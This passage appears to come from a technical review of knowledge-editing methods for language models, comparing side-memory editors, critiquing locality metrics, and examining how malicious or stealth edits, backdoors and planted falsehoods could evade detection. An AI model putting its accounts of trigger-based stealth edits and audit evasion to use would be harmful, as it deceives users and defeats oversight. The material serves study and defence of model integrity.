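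Another of their tests shows that frozen weights don't guarantee locality. They edited BERT, an older language model that they had trained to sort US Supreme Court cases by topic. After 381 edits, its accuracy on earlier cases had fallen from 0.99 to 0.81. None of the original weights had changed, so the damage must have come from stored edits that applied to the wrong cases.

On larger models that generate text, GRACE has the opposite problem. *WISE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested it on Llama 2 7B with ZsRE. After 1,000 edits, reliability was 0.93 and locality 1.00, but generality was only 0.08. Wang, Li and colleagues suggest that the vector for a single token captures meaning poorly in such models, so rewordings match no key.

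That explanation fits the generality score of 0.36 after one edit, which is the same as the unedited model's score on the benchmark. It doesn't fit the generality score of 0.08, because questions that match no key get the original model's answers and should still score about 0.36. Some rewordings probably matched the wrong key.

### How WISE shares one memory among many edits

WISE stores its edits in $W'$, a copy of the matrix $W$ that turns keys into values in one feed-forward layer, usually a fairly late one. It trains only the copy. Because $W'$ is a full matrix rather than a list of separate answers, the edits may also work for wordings that were not in the training data.

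The routing score measures how differently the two matrices treat an input. If $k$ is the key that the input produces, the score is

$$s(x) = \|(W' - W)\,k\|$$

WISE uses the copy if the score is above a threshold and the original matrix if it isn't. The threshold is the lowest score of any edited prompt so far, so one low-scoring edit lowers it for every input.

Training has to keep the scores of edited and unrelated prompts apart. WISE therefore adds a penalty for each edited prompt $x_e$ and unrelated prompt $x_i$:

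$$\max(0,\, s(x_i) - 5) + \max(0,\, 20 - s(x_e)) + \max(0,\, 10 - (s(x_e) - s(x_i)))$$

If the edit scores 24 and the unrelated prompt scores 3, the penalty is zero. If they score 12 and 7, the penalty is $2 + 8 + 5 = 15$, and training pushes the scores apart.

Many edits in one matrix can interfere with each other, so WISE divides them into groups. It trains a separate copy of the matrix on each group, using a random mask that allows only some entries to change. With two groups and masks that each cover 20% of the matrix, only about 4% of entries can change in both copies. WISE then merges the copies with Ties-Merge, an existing technique that discards small changes, chooses a sign for each entry where the copies disagree, and averages the changes that have that sign.

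After 1,000 ZsRE edits, WISE reached a reliability of 0.77, a generality of 0.72 and a locality of 1.00 on Llama 2 7B. On Mistral 7B the scores were 0.70, 0.67 and 1.00. WISE has somewhat lower reliability than GRACE but far higher generality.

When Wang and colleagues trained WISE without the routing penalty, locality on Llama 2 7B fell to 0.72, while reliability rose to 0.84 and generality to 0.79. WISE therefore shares GRACE's trade-off, although its threshold applies to a learned score instead of a distance.

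### Early edits fade

WISE protects the original model from edits much better than it protects edits from each other. *Knowledge Decoupling via Orthogonal Projection for Lifelong Editing of Large Language Models* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2025) tracks the first 50 edits in a longer sequence. After 3,000 edits with WISE, reliability on those 50 had dropped by an average of 36% and generality by 33%. In one example, one edit set the answer to a question as "Swan River", and the next set the answer to another as "Smith River". The model then answered the first question with "Smithan River".

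The proposed remedy, KDE, applies AlphaEdit's idea to the side memory. After each edit, KDE uses singular value decomposition to find the main directions of the keys that the edit produced, and saves them. It then removes those directions from later updates, so a new edit should not change the outputs for earlier keys. After 3,000 edits with KDE, reliability on the first 50 edits had fallen by 11% and generality by 12%.

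KDE also stops training the routing after an initial run of edits. Xu and colleagues found that learning new facts and keeping the scores apart interfered with each other over long sequences of edits. At 2,000 edits, training for both throughout gave a reliability of 0.70 and a locality of 0.79. Dropping the routing penalty raised reliability to 0.93 and locality to 0.89.

The crowding that limits weight editors can also occur inside a side memory if all the edits share one matrix. Xu and colleagues report that KDE saved an average of nine directions per edit over 1,000 edits to Llama 2 7B. Keys in that model have 11,008 entries, so the edits had used about 9,000 of the 11,008 available directions. This may be why KDE's reliability fell from 0.95 at 1,000 edits to 0.81 at 5,000.

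### What HoReN changes

In *HoReN* (May 2026), Fang, Xie and Ran go back to storing edits separately and improve how prompts are matched to them. They argue that a key's direction carries the prompt's meaning, while its length mostly reflects wording and other incidental features. HoReN averages the vectors for the last part of the prompt, usually 60% of its tokens, and scales the result to length 1. It compares this query with the stored keys by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, a stored edit applies if the similarity is above 0.85.

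Before making the comparison, HoReN moves the query slightly towards the stored keys it most resembles. The idea comes from Hopfield networks, a model of memory in which a noisy input moves step by step towards a stored pattern. For a query $q$ and keys $k_i$, HoReN computes

$$p_i = \frac{e^{20\, q\cdot k_i}}{\sum_j e^{20\, q\cdot k_j}}, \qquad q' \propto 0.9\,q + 0.1\,m$$

where $m$ is the average of the keys, weighted by $p_i$ and scaled to length 1. HoReN scales $q'$ to length 1 as well. A rewording usually resembles one key much more than the rest, so it moves towards that key. An unrelated query resembles many keys about equally and should barely move.

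Fang and colleagues tested these changes one at a time, with 1,000 ZsRE edits to Llama 3.1 8B. Unscaled matching gave a generality of 0.07. Scaling raised it to 0.33, and adding the Hopfield step raised it to 0.93. Locality stayed at 0.99 or above throughout. But when they repeated the Hopfield step eight or more times, locality fell to about 0.07, because even unrelated queries ended up close to a stored key.

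The second gain is surprisingly large for such a small step. If one key receives all the weight, a query with a similarity of 0.82 moves to about 0.85. For such queries, the step has almost the same effect as lowering the threshold to 0.82. The test kept the threshold fixed, so it doesn't show how much of the gain a lower threshold alone would have produced.

The results also hold up over long sequences. After 50,000 ZsRE edits to Llama 3.1 8B, HoReN's reliability was still above 0.99 and its generality above 0.91, but its locality had fallen from 1.00 to 0.89. The original weights hadn't changed, so the likely cause is that a fuller codebook has more keys that an unrelated question can match by accident.

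ZsRE is an easy test of locality, the share of unrelated answers that stay the same after editing, because its unrelated questions have little in common with the edits. WikiBigEdit, a benchmark built from Wikidata, tests locality with other facts about the edited subjects. There, HoReN's locality was 0.65 after 1,000 edits and 0.63 after 3,000, compared with 0.19 and 0.17 for AlphaEdit. HoReN never changes the model's weights, yet about a third of these answers still changed.

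HoReN also has trouble with facts that change twice. If Germany gets another chancellor and the operator edits the same prompt again, HoReN adds a second entry with an identical key and a different answer. The published rule doesn't settle which entry applies, and Fang and colleagues leave conflicts between edits over time to future work. GRACE's split rule doesn't solve the problem either, because the distance between identical keys is zero, so both radii become zero and neither edit applies.

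### The editors compared

*Think and Recall* (Wang, Ying and colleagues, 2025) introduced LLP, which reaches similar scores with a different design. LLP looks for a matching edit at several layers and, if enough of them agree, inserts a few trained vectors at a later layer, where they act like extra words in the prompt. Its locality comes almost entirely from the matching step, since inserting edits without it lowered locality to between 15% and 48%, depending on the layer.

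The table gives results on ZsRE. The Llama 2 scores come from Xu and colleagues and the Llama 3.1 scores from Fang and colleagues, except LLP's scores, which come from *Think and Recall*.

| Editor | Model | Edits | Reliability | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | Llama 2 7B | 5,000 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| WISE | Llama 2 7B | 5,000 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| KDE | Llama 2 7B | 5,000 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
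| GRACE | Llama 3.1 8B | 10,000 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| WISE | Llama 3.1 8B | 10,000 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.98 |
| HoReN | Llama 3.1 8B | 10,000 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| LLP | Llama 3.1 8B | 10,000 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

Small differences between these scores mean little, because each group chose its own settings. For GRACE on Llama 3.1 8B after 1,000 ZsRE edits, Fang and colleagues measured a reliability of 0.99, while *Think and Recall* reports 0.38. Both found poor generality, at 0.05 and 0.25 respectively.

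HoReN also beat the weight editors that Fang and colleagues tested. After 10,000 edits to Llama 3.1 8B, UltraEdit had a reliability of 0.86 but a locality of 0.42, and AlphaEdit had collapsed. The locality score compares the model's answers before and after editing, so any change lowers it, even an improvement. Fang and colleagues didn't test the batch-equivalent editors, which did much better than AlphaEdit in long sequences of edits.

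Side memories need computation and storage at run time that weight edits don't. Fang and colleagues measured about 100 milliseconds per query for GRACE and HoReN on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 30 for WISE and AlphaEdit. HoReN's values take up about four million numbers per thousand edits, and its keys bring the total to roughly eight million. At 50,000 edits, that would be around 400 million numbers, or 5% of the model's size.

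### Who can remove a stored edit

Hartvigsen and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use any editor, including theirs, to make a model more hateful. They argue that GRACE makes misuse easier to trace than weight editing does, because people can detach the codebook, inspect it and undo its edits. Wang and colleagues likewise point out in *WISE* that users can discard the side memory if its edits prove harmful. However, a comparison in *Think and Recall* lists neither GRACE nor WISE as having detachable edits.

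The disagreement may arise because removing every edit is different from removing one. In both designs, deleting the whole side memory restores the original model exactly. Deleting a single edit from WISE is much harder, because training and merging have spread it through a matrix shared with all the other edits.

Deleting a single entry from GRACE isn't always the same as undoing a single edit. In the T5 test, each entry served about seven edits on average. Deletion also doesn't restore the radii that shrank when the entry was added. In the worked example, removing the Austrian key would leave the German one with a radius of 0.7, so the reworded question would still get the wrong answer. LLP has a similar limit, because it can combine several facts about the same subject into one entry.

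The claim holds best for an operator who runs the model and knows about the memory. They can ask any question with the memory on and then off, using the unedited model as a reference. With GRACE or HoReN, they can also check what answer each entry's value produces. This is an advantage over searching a changed weight matrix.

Inspecting the stored edits still takes work. A key is a list of numbers, and nobody can tell from reading it which questions will match. GRACE and HoReN record the intended answer with each entry, but the lookup doesn't use this label, so a false label wouldn't affect how the edit works. If a false fact came in through an automated editing pipeline, its entry would look like any other correction unless the operator had recorded where each request came from. The original weights need checking too, since an insider who can write to the memory may also be able to change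 the weights.

A user who sees only the model's answers gets none of these benefits. They can't switch the memory off or list its entries, and may not know that it exists. A malicious entry with a small radius would leave nearly all the other answers they see unchanged.

A careful person who downloads a model can check for a side memory, because it needs extra stored numbers and extra code to run the lookup. But a redistributor could merge harmful edits into the ordinary weights before publishing the model, or use a weight editor from the start, and the recipient would have no separate memory to remove. Without routing, a large set of edits would probably disturb unrelated answers enough for someone to notice, but Eskandar and colleagues' single-edit tests showed that one false fact need not.

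## How locality is measured, and what the measurements miss

A score that counts matches with a benchmark's stored answers can stay almost the same while a model's behaviour changes a great deal, so people who rely on it may not notice that the model has been disturbed. The score of 20.8 after 10,000 edits in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* appears to be of this kind.

### Five measures on one query

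Suppose someone edits a model so that the Louvre is in Rome instead of Paris. (Researchers often test with false facts, because a model that then answers "Rome" must have got it from the edit.) The prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" should be unaffected. Here are some invented probabilities for the next token, as if the model knew only six:

| | Paris | France | the | Europe | London | Rome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
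| Before the edit | 60% | 20% | 10% | 5% | 4% | 1% |
| After the edit | 20% | 5% | 10% | 5% | 45% | 15% |

The simplest measure is accuracy against a stored answer. For $N$ unrelated queries $q_j$ with stored answers $y_j$, it is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat y^*(q_j) = y_j\right]$$

where $\hat y^*(q_j)$ is the edited model's answer and the bracket counts 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't. The stored answer is "Paris" and the edited model now says "London", so this query scores 0.

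A looser version gives credit for each token. The tester feeds the model the question together with the stored answer, a procedure called teacher forcing, and checks at each position whether the model's top prediction matches the next stored token. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a man called Mike who works at the Illinois Institute of Technology. A model that would have answered "Massachusetts Institute of Technology" gets the first word wrong, but once it has been fed "Illinois", "Institute of Technology" is easy to predict. If each word is one token, the model scores 75% even though its own answer would have been wrong.

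The preference measure compares only two answers. A query passes if the edited model gives the old answer $o$ a higher probability than the edit's answer $o^*$:

$$P^*(o \mid q) > P^*(o^* \mid q)$$

The Eiffel Tower query passes, since 20% for Paris is more than 15% for Rome. It passes even though the model's answer is London.

The neighbourhood score, from the CounterFact benchmark, is the share of "neighbour" queries that pass this test. Neighbours are other subjects for which the edited subject's old answer is correct. If an edit changes the Louvre's location from Paris, for example, the Eiffel Tower is a neighbour because it is also in Paris. A companion score, the neighbourhood magnitude, is the gap $P^*(o) - P^*(o^*)$. It falls here from 59 percentage points to 5, so it does show the damage. *HiEdit* (2026), which introduces a recent lifelong editor, still scores CounterFact by comparing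 the probabilities of the two answers.

The last two measures need a reference model. One is the KL divergence $D_{KL}(P \,\|\, P^*)$ between the next-token probabilities before the edit, $P$, and after it, $P^*$. For this query it is about 0.81, a large change. Top-$k$ overlap takes the $k$ most probable next tokens before the edit, $S_k$, and after it, $S_k^*$, and counts how many they share:

$$\frac{|S_k \cap S_k^*|}{k}$$

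With $k = 1$ the overlap is 0, because London has replaced Paris in first place. With $k = 3$ the lists are (Paris, France, "the") and (London, Paris, Rome), which share only Paris, so the overlap is one third.

Accuracy against the stored answer can also be low when the edit hasn't changed the model's response. If the model replied "It's in the French capital" before the edit and still does, the divergence is zero and the overlap is 100%, but the accuracy is 0 because the model never says "Paris". *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) avoids this problem by defining locality as giving the same response before and after the edit.

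### Stored answers the model never gave

*Editing the Mind of Giants* (Hsueh, Huang et al., 2024), a survey of editing's side effects, defines the locality set as questions outside the edit's scope that the original model answers correctly. This condition is sensible, since an edit can't preserve knowledge the model never had, but benchmarks often don't meet it.

Liu and colleagues asked an unedited Llama 3 8B model 2,000 locality questions from ZsRE and used gpt-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, to judge whether each reply was consistent with the stored answer. Only about 33% were, and just 0.5% of those consistent replies matched the stored wording exactly. Token-by-token accuracy was 40.6% on the questions with consistent replies and 37.6% on the rest. This small gap suggests that token-by-token accuracy mostly reflects how predictable the answer's later words are.

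The result was better on CounterFact, where 51% of the unedited model's replies were consistent with the stored answer. The model passed the preference test on 97.6% of those questions, but also on 81.2% of the questions where its reply contradicted the stored answer. A pass is therefore weak evidence that the model would have given the stored answer.

### Loosening the protection on old knowledge

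Liu and colleagues then damaged a model by controlled amounts. They varied MEMIT's weight on preserving old knowledge from 1.5 million down to 150 and made 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B at each setting. On CounterFact, the average disturbance to the protected values in the first edited layer grew nearly three thousandfold across this range. The scores, in per cent except for KL, were:

| Weight on old knowledge | CounterFact: preference | CounterFact: KL | CounterFact: same top token | ZsRE: token accuracy | ZsRE: KL | ZsRE: same top token |
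|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 89.3 | 0 | 100 | 38.5 | 0 | 100 |
| 1,500,000 | 89.7 | 0.015 | 95.4 | 39.4 | 0.046 | 82.6 |
| 150,000 | 89.2 | 0.127 | 86.5 | 42.2 | 0.448 | 56.0 |
| 15,000 (usual) | 87.7 | 0.431 | 76.8 | 43.4 | 0.659 | 43.6 |
| 1,500 | 87.2 | 0.539 | 74.3 | 43.1 | 0.761 | 38.4 |
| 150 | 87.1 | 0.552 | 74.1 | 42.9 | 1.032 | 29.4 |

At the usual setting, the model's top next token changed on 23.2% of the unrelated queries. Its preference score on CounterFact fell only from 89.3 to 87.7, which most readers would take to mean there were almost no side effects.

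Exact-match accuracy on CounterFact, the kind of score behind that 20.8, rose slightly from 21.3% for the unedited model to between 22.2% and 23.8% for every edited one. The 10,000-edit result may still be good, and the MMLU scores reported with it separately support it, but its locality score provides very little evidence either way.

On ZsRE, the old measure, token accuracy, moved in the wrong direction, rising from 38.5% to 43.4% at the usual setting even though the top next token changed on more than half of the queries. It probably rose because the edits also teach the model to answer in the benchmark's short style, as UltraEdit's million edits seem to have done. Exact matches also rose, from 0.2% to 5.2%.

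Liu and colleagues summarise the sweep with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, −1 when one reverses the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated. They find that KL divergence and top-$k$ overlap track the disturbance perfectly, and conclude that the old measures correlate only weakly with it.

That description slightly understates how well the preference measure works and overstates how well the others do. The preference score's $\tau$ on CounterFact is 0.87, and the only pair out of order is the unedited model and the most lightly edited one. Its weakness is that it varies by only 2.6 points across the whole sweep, compared with 25.9 for the top token. On ZsRE, the published $\tau$ values are 0.73 for exact matches and 0.60 for token accuracy, but they omit the sign. Calculating them from the scores shows that both are negative, meaning that more damage mostly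 went with a higher score.

The preference measure is sometimes more sensitive. On Qwen2.5-7B, at the usual setting, it fell from 85.8 to 73.8 on CounterFact, while 61.2% of top tokens stayed the same. On ZsRE, token accuracy for that model rose from 38.6% to 45.8%, even though only 13.2% of top tokens stayed the same.

The perfect correlations for the new measures should also be discounted somewhat. MEMIT's protection term limits how far the edited layers depart from their original outputs, and KL divergence measures how far the model's final output departs from the original, so the two should move together. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the strength of the protection term is only a proxy for locality and doesn't fully determine it.

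### Which editor preserves the most

The choice of locality measure changes which editor looks best. Liu and colleagues made 2,000 edits with each of ten editors and compared the editors' rankings on CounterFact and ZsRE. On Llama 3 8B, the rank correlation ($\tau$) between the two benchmarks averaged 0.10 under the old locality measures, so an editor's rank on one barely predicted its rank on the other. The correlation averaged 0.82 under the measures that use a reference model. The corresponding averages were 0.11 and 0.62 on GPT2-XL, and −0.18 and 0.72 on Qwen2.5-7B.

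Part of that instability comes from comparing different measures. ZsRE has no false target answers, so the preference measure can't be used there, and one of the two old rankings compares preference on CounterFact with token accuracy on ZsRE. Those could reasonably give different results. But exact-match accuracy is the same measure on both benchmarks, and its $\tau$ on Llama 3 8B was still only 0.28.

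Some of the Llama 3 8B results, in per cent, show how far apart the measures can be:

| Editor | CounterFact: edit success | CounterFact: preference | CounterFact: same top token | ZsRE: edit success | ZsRE: token accuracy | ZsRE: same top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6 | 89.3 | 100 | 38.1 | 38.6 | 100 |
| MEMIT | 97.4 | 87.7 | 76.8 | 92.3 | 43.3 | 46.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 95.6 | 87.2 | 71.2 | 90.8 | 45.3 | 32.6 |
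| AdaEdit | 99.0 | 84.1 | 62.4 | 92.7 | 48.0 | 13.8 |
| WISE | 18.0 | 83.4 | 97.7 | 40.6 | 39.3 | 53.1 |
| RLEdit | 57.8 | 49.2 | 2.6 | 71.0 | 36.7 | 1.7 |

AdaEdit has the best token accuracy on ZsRE, more than nine points above the unedited model, yet it changed the top token on 86% of the unrelated queries. AlphaEdit is within half a point of MEMIT on preference but changed the top token on unrelated queries clearly more often.

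This table probably understates how well WISE and RLEdit perform. Liu and colleagues made all 2,000 edits in one batch, because edits made one after another shift the protected keys and would have obscured the effect they wanted to isolate. WISE and RLEdit were built for edits that arrive over time. WISE did much better in its own paper but hardly edited anything here, and an editor that barely changes a model will naturally preserve its behaviour. RLEdit also did much better in Ma and colleagues' tests with small batches. Because of the batch design, the study also can't show how the new measures behave over a long sequence of edits.

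The new measures are also limited because they use only the probabilities for the first token of the reply. A model could start with "The" both before and after an edit and then name a different city. It could also switch from "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" to "Paris", which changes the first token but not the fact. Much of the change on ZsRE may be rewording like this. At MEMIT's usual setting in the sweep, only 43.6% of top tokens stayed the same, but the ten most probable tokens still overlapped by 70.3%. The 43.6% is not the share of facts that survived, because a first token can change when the fact doesn't, and the reverse.

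### Asking closer to the edit

Researchers had seen some of these problems by 2023. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues, 2023) tested one edit at a time on GPT-J and two versions of GPT-2, all small and old by current standards. After ROME edited GPT-2 to place the Louvre in Rome, mentioning the Louvre made the model complete "Obama was born in" with "Rome" and raised the scores of related words such as "Vatican". The researchers called such edits "loud facts".

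CounterFact's ordinary prompts don't mention the edited subject, so they rarely reveal this. The improved benchmark, CounterFact+, puts the edited statement before each neighbour query, as in "The Louvre is in Rome. The Eiffel Tower is in". On GPT-J, ROME's neighbourhood score fell from 0.79 to 0.33. The unedited model's score also fell, from 0.83 to 0.63, probably because language models tend to repeat text from the prompt. A little under half of ROME's drop may therefore have nothing to do with the edit to the model.

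The extra sentence also reversed the ranking of MEMIT and constrained fine-tuning. MEMIT had led by 0.82 to 0.79, but with it fine-tuning led by 0.54 to 0.40. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues also added KL divergence to the benchmark, and the extra sentence raised it about fivefold for ROME and elevenfold for MEMIT.

Side-memory editors can fail the same test. One of them, SERAC, uses a trained classifier to decide when a stored edit applies. In the GPT-J results that Hsueh and colleagues collected, it scored 99.5 on other facts about the edited subject, but 39.2 when an edited example came before an unrelated question. The example presumably led the classifier to apply an edit that was irrelevant to the question.

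### What the changed answers turn into

*KLOD* (Jeong, Kim and Kang, 2026) measures locality as the share of answer positions at which the edited and original models rank the same token first. It then examines what the top-ranked token changed to at the other positions.

KLOD is an editor based on fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning keeps raising the new answer's probability and doesn't constrain the probabilities of the alternatives. KLOD stops raising it at 85% and penalises changes in the relative probabilities of everything else. If "The Louvre is in" starts with the probabilities in the first row of the earlier table, then once Rome reaches 85%, the remaining 15% should be shared in the old proportions, with Paris at about 9% and France at about 3%. Another penalty keeps the model's predictions within the prompt close to what they were before the edit.

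After 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B, KLOD had a reliability of 99.7% and a locality of 44.75%. Ordinary fine-tuning of the same layer, known as LocFT-BF, had about the same reliability but a locality of only 1.87%. KLOD's edits worked less often on reworded prompts, though, at 47.4% compared with 55.8% for LocFT-BF. Jeong and colleagues trained on all 3,000 edits together in 25 passes, so their results don't show what would happen if the edits arrived one by one, even though they call the procedure sequential editing.

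They split the damage into leaks, where the first choice changes to a token from the edit's new answer, and all other changes:

$$100 - \text{locality} = \text{leaks} + \text{other changes}$$

| Llama 3 8B, 3,000 edits | Total damage | Leaks | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact, without KLOD's two penalties | 97.98 | 18.95 | 79.03 |
| CounterFact, full KLOD | 55.25 | 12.02 | 43.23 |
| ZsRE, without KLOD's two penalties | 49.07 | 0.09 | 48.97 |
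| ZsRE, full KLOD | 13.53 | 0.05 | 13.48 |

Leaks, in which the answer to an unrelated prompt changes to the edit's answer, make up about a fifth of the damage on CounterFact and almost none of it on ZsRE. This helps explain why the preference measure changes so little. It checks only whether the edit's answer has become more likely than the old one, and most damaged answers change to something other than the edit's answer, as when the model places the Eiffel Tower in London.

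The split probably undercounts leaks because it compares each unrelated query only with its paired edit. If the model gave the answer from one of the other 2,999 edits, that would count as an "other change". ZsRE's unrelated questions also have little to do with their paired edits, so few leaks from those edits are likely.

### Why general benchmarks are a weaker test

Many papers cite scores on broad benchmarks as evidence of locality. Jeong and colleagues averaged scores on five such benchmarks, covering school mathematics, general knowledge, open questions, film reviews and translation. When they removed KLOD's penalty on the relative probabilities of other answers, locality on CounterFact fell from 44.75% to 9.15%, but the benchmark average barely changed, from 60.77 to 60.78. UltraEdit averaged 60.80 on the same benchmarks, close to the unedited model's 62.11, but its locality was 6.38%.

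Weight edits mostly disturb keys that overlap with the edited one, and an arithmetic problem about apples or a film review probably produces keys that overlap very little with the Louvre's. Benchmarks tend to score only the final choice, so if the model's probability that a positive review is positive drops from 95% to 70%, its answer still counts as correct. Any damage is then averaged with results from thousands of items the edit did not affect.

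Queries close to the edit are a stricter test, but facts can be close in ways other than subject matter. Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, show that editing a political fact can change a model's answer about music. Their method, CLaRE, calculates the cosine similarity between the model's internal vectors for two facts before any edit. It takes each vector at the last token of the fact's subject, in the last of the layers thought to store facts. They used it on 1,000 pairs of facts per model, editing one fact in each pair and measuring the change in the other.

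On Llama 3 8B, the rank correlation between this similarity and the change in the other answer's log-probability was between 0.70 and 0.80 for five editors. For an older method based on gradients, it was 0.31 to 0.47. Baser and colleagues chose the pairs to cover a wide range of effect sizes, which makes a high correlation more likely than with random pairs. Still, a tester who knows the edit can use CLaRE to find the facts most likely to be damaged, including some that a search by topic would miss.

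An auditor looking for an unknown edit doesn't know which facts to test. If the edit changed a fact about the Louvre, for example, they couldn't choose related facts to test unless they already suspected the Louvre. They have to compare the original and edited models on a wide range of facts and hope that some are close enough to the edit to reveal it.

### What counts as unrelated

All of these measures depend on the tester's list of answers that should stay the same, which should leave out any answer that the edit ought to change as a consequence. RippleEdits is a benchmark that tests such consequences. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) explains its tests with an example in which an edit changes who the musician Prince's sibling is. The model's answer about the sibling's profession should then change to the new sibling's profession, but its answer about who Prince's mother is should stay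 the same.

*ChainEdit* (2025) uses a case that is harder to judge. If an edit makes Carol the father of Alice, the paper says Alice's mother should change to Carol's spouse, because a person's mother is their father's spouse. That is often true, but many people's parents aren't married to each other. If the model still names the old mother, a tester who accepts the rule would mark the edit as failed. If it names Carol's spouse, a tester who rejects the rule would mark the change as damage.

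Even the classification of the tests is unsettled. Hsueh and colleagues list "subject aliasing" among the locality measures in RippleEdits, though most papers would call it a measure of generality. An edited model passes if it gives the edited answer when asked for the sibling of Prince Roger Nelson, Prince's full name.

The same editor can pass one locality test and do poorly on another. *SUIT* (2025) reports RippleEdits results for 100 single edits, where AlphaEdit scored a perfect 1.000 on preservation but 0.597 on relation specificity, which tests other facts, such as who Prince's mother is. The second score measures accuracy, so some of the shortfall may come from questions the model got wrong before the edit.

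Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested five editors on GPT-J in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*. On average, 62.5% of the consequences that should have changed after an edit did so, but 64.7% of the nearby facts that should have stayed the same went from right to wrong.

Such figures depend on sorting the facts correctly. Huang and colleagues checked samples of the lists that their own editor builds automatically, and found no mistakes or contradictions in 92.5% of the sampled lists for RippleEdits and 87.0% of those for ZsRE.

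Comparing an edited model with a reference model shows where they differ, but somebody has to decide whether each difference is legitimate. After an edit that updates Germany's chancellor, for example, a correct change in the chancellor's party from the SPD to the CDU would produce a large KL divergence, just as damage would.

### What a high locality score is worth

The argument that locality hides harmful edits depends on edited models looking unchanged to the people checking them. A high locality score is evidence only about the inputs tested and the part of the output that the test measures. AdaEdit's results on ZsRE show that stored-answer tests can provide very little evidence about heavily edited models.

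A defender who can run the original model alongside the edited one can detect edits much more easily. After 2,000 MEMIT edits, a preference score of 87.7 would give them little reason to look further, but they would probably notice that the first token had changed on nearly a quarter of unrelated CounterFact queries. Much of the editing that the literature credits with good locality is therefore detectable by comparing the two models.

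Most of this evidence comes from models with thousands of edits, but an attacker may need only one. The single-edit results from 2023 show that side effects can appear when the prompt mentions the edited subject. This is most useful to someone who already suspects that subject was edited.

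## The case that locality hides malicious edits

Most people who download a model aren't checking whether someone has changed a particular fact. They ask a few ordinary questions, perhaps look at some benchmark scores, and start using it. Youssef and colleagues think this makes editing dangerous. An edit with good locality leaves the answers to those questions and the scores unchanged, so users have no reason to look further.

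### Why an attacker might choose editing

In their 2025 position paper at ICML, a major machine-learning conference, Youssef and colleagues make four arguments, and locality matters most in the one about editors. Editing software is free and needs little programming skill. Most editors can change a fact from a single example, while common fine-tuning methods need hundreds, and a model with edited weights runs as fast as the original. The edits also tend to work. On GPT2-XL, an early open model, ROME produced the new answer for 99.8% of edited prompts and 88.1% of rewordings. Most editors also score well on locality, which Youssef and colleagues read as a sign of stealth.

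The second argument is that researchers have already used editors to do harm in experiments. They have planted falsehoods, bias and backdoors in models, and weakened their safety training. In one experiment that Youssef and colleagues review, editing a single unethical answer into a model made it give more unethical answers on other topics. In another, false facts spread from edited models to unedited ones as the models exchanged messages.

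An attacker can publish an edited model on a hosting site that doesn't check uploads, under a name that resembles the original developer's. Users tend to trust fluent text, and when they notice a false answer, they are likely to assume it is one of the model's ordinary mistakes. Most AI laws deal with how developers train their models. Youssef and colleagues name the EU's AI Act as the main exception because it also covers deliberate tampering.

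The resemblance between malicious edits and ordinary mistakes may support the case more than the locality scores do. Locality keeps the model's other behaviour normal, but it can't hide the false answer from someone who asks the edited question. The edit then goes undetected only if that person dismisses the answer as an ordinary mistake.

Critics could reply that a malicious edit would expose the attacker by damaging the model. Youssef and colleagues accept that some single ROME edits have made a model collapse, but they point to revised versions of ROME that avoid the collapse.

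Another objection is that editing adds nothing new, because unedited models already contain errors and bias. Youssef and colleagues answer that the usual tools for finding misinformation and bias rely on systematic patterns, which an edited model may not show. Their answer seems right for a single false claim about the moon landing, but it fits biased and unsafe edits less well because the effects of those edits often spread to other topics.

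One defence that Youssef and colleagues propose would give the developer control over locality. Developers would train a model so that any edit made without a private key damages its general abilities. An honest editor with the key could still correct the model without damaging it, while an attacker without the key would leave it obviously broken. They admit that this defence may be hard to build.

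### The odds that a random test finds a narrow edit

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Stealth edits to large language models*, worked out how likely a tester is to stumble on a very narrow edit. They consider an edit that changes the response to a single prompt, the trigger. It acts only when a prompt's internal vector points in almost the same direction as the trigger's. The chance that some other prompt activates it depends on how widely prompts are spread out inside the model. Sutton and colleagues measure that spread as the intrinsic dimension:

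$$n(\mathcal{D}, \delta) = -1 - \log_2 P\big(\langle x - y,\; y\rangle \ge \delta\big)$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are the vectors of two prompts drawn at random from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$, the angle brackets mean a dot product, and $\delta$ is a tolerance. When $\delta$ is zero, the condition holds if $x$ reaches at least as far as $y$ in $y$'s direction. For points spread evenly along a line from −1 to 1, this happens a quarter of the time, so $n = -1 + 2 = 1$. For points spread evenly through a ball in $d$ dimensions, $n = d$, so each extra dimension halves the probability.

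To get from this definition to a bound, let $q$ be the chance that one random test prompt activates the edit. Two independent prompts both activate it with probability $q^2$. When that happens, both vectors point almost the same way as the trigger's, so they also point almost the same way as each other. If $\delta$ matches how close a prompt has to be, the chance that two random prompts lie that close together is $2^{-(1+n)}$. Therefore

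$$q^2 \le 2^{-(1+n)} \quad\text{and so}\quad q \le 2^{-(1+n)/2}$$

With an intrinsic dimension of 20, the limit is $2^{-10.5}$, or about 0.0007, so a tester who tries 10,000 random prompts should expect at most seven hits. With an intrinsic dimension of 40, the limit is about 0.0000007, or one hit in roughly 1.5 million prompts. To have a 95% chance of at least one hit, the tester would need at least 4,300 prompts in the first case and 4.4 million in the second. The tester would also have to recognise that the reply was wrong.

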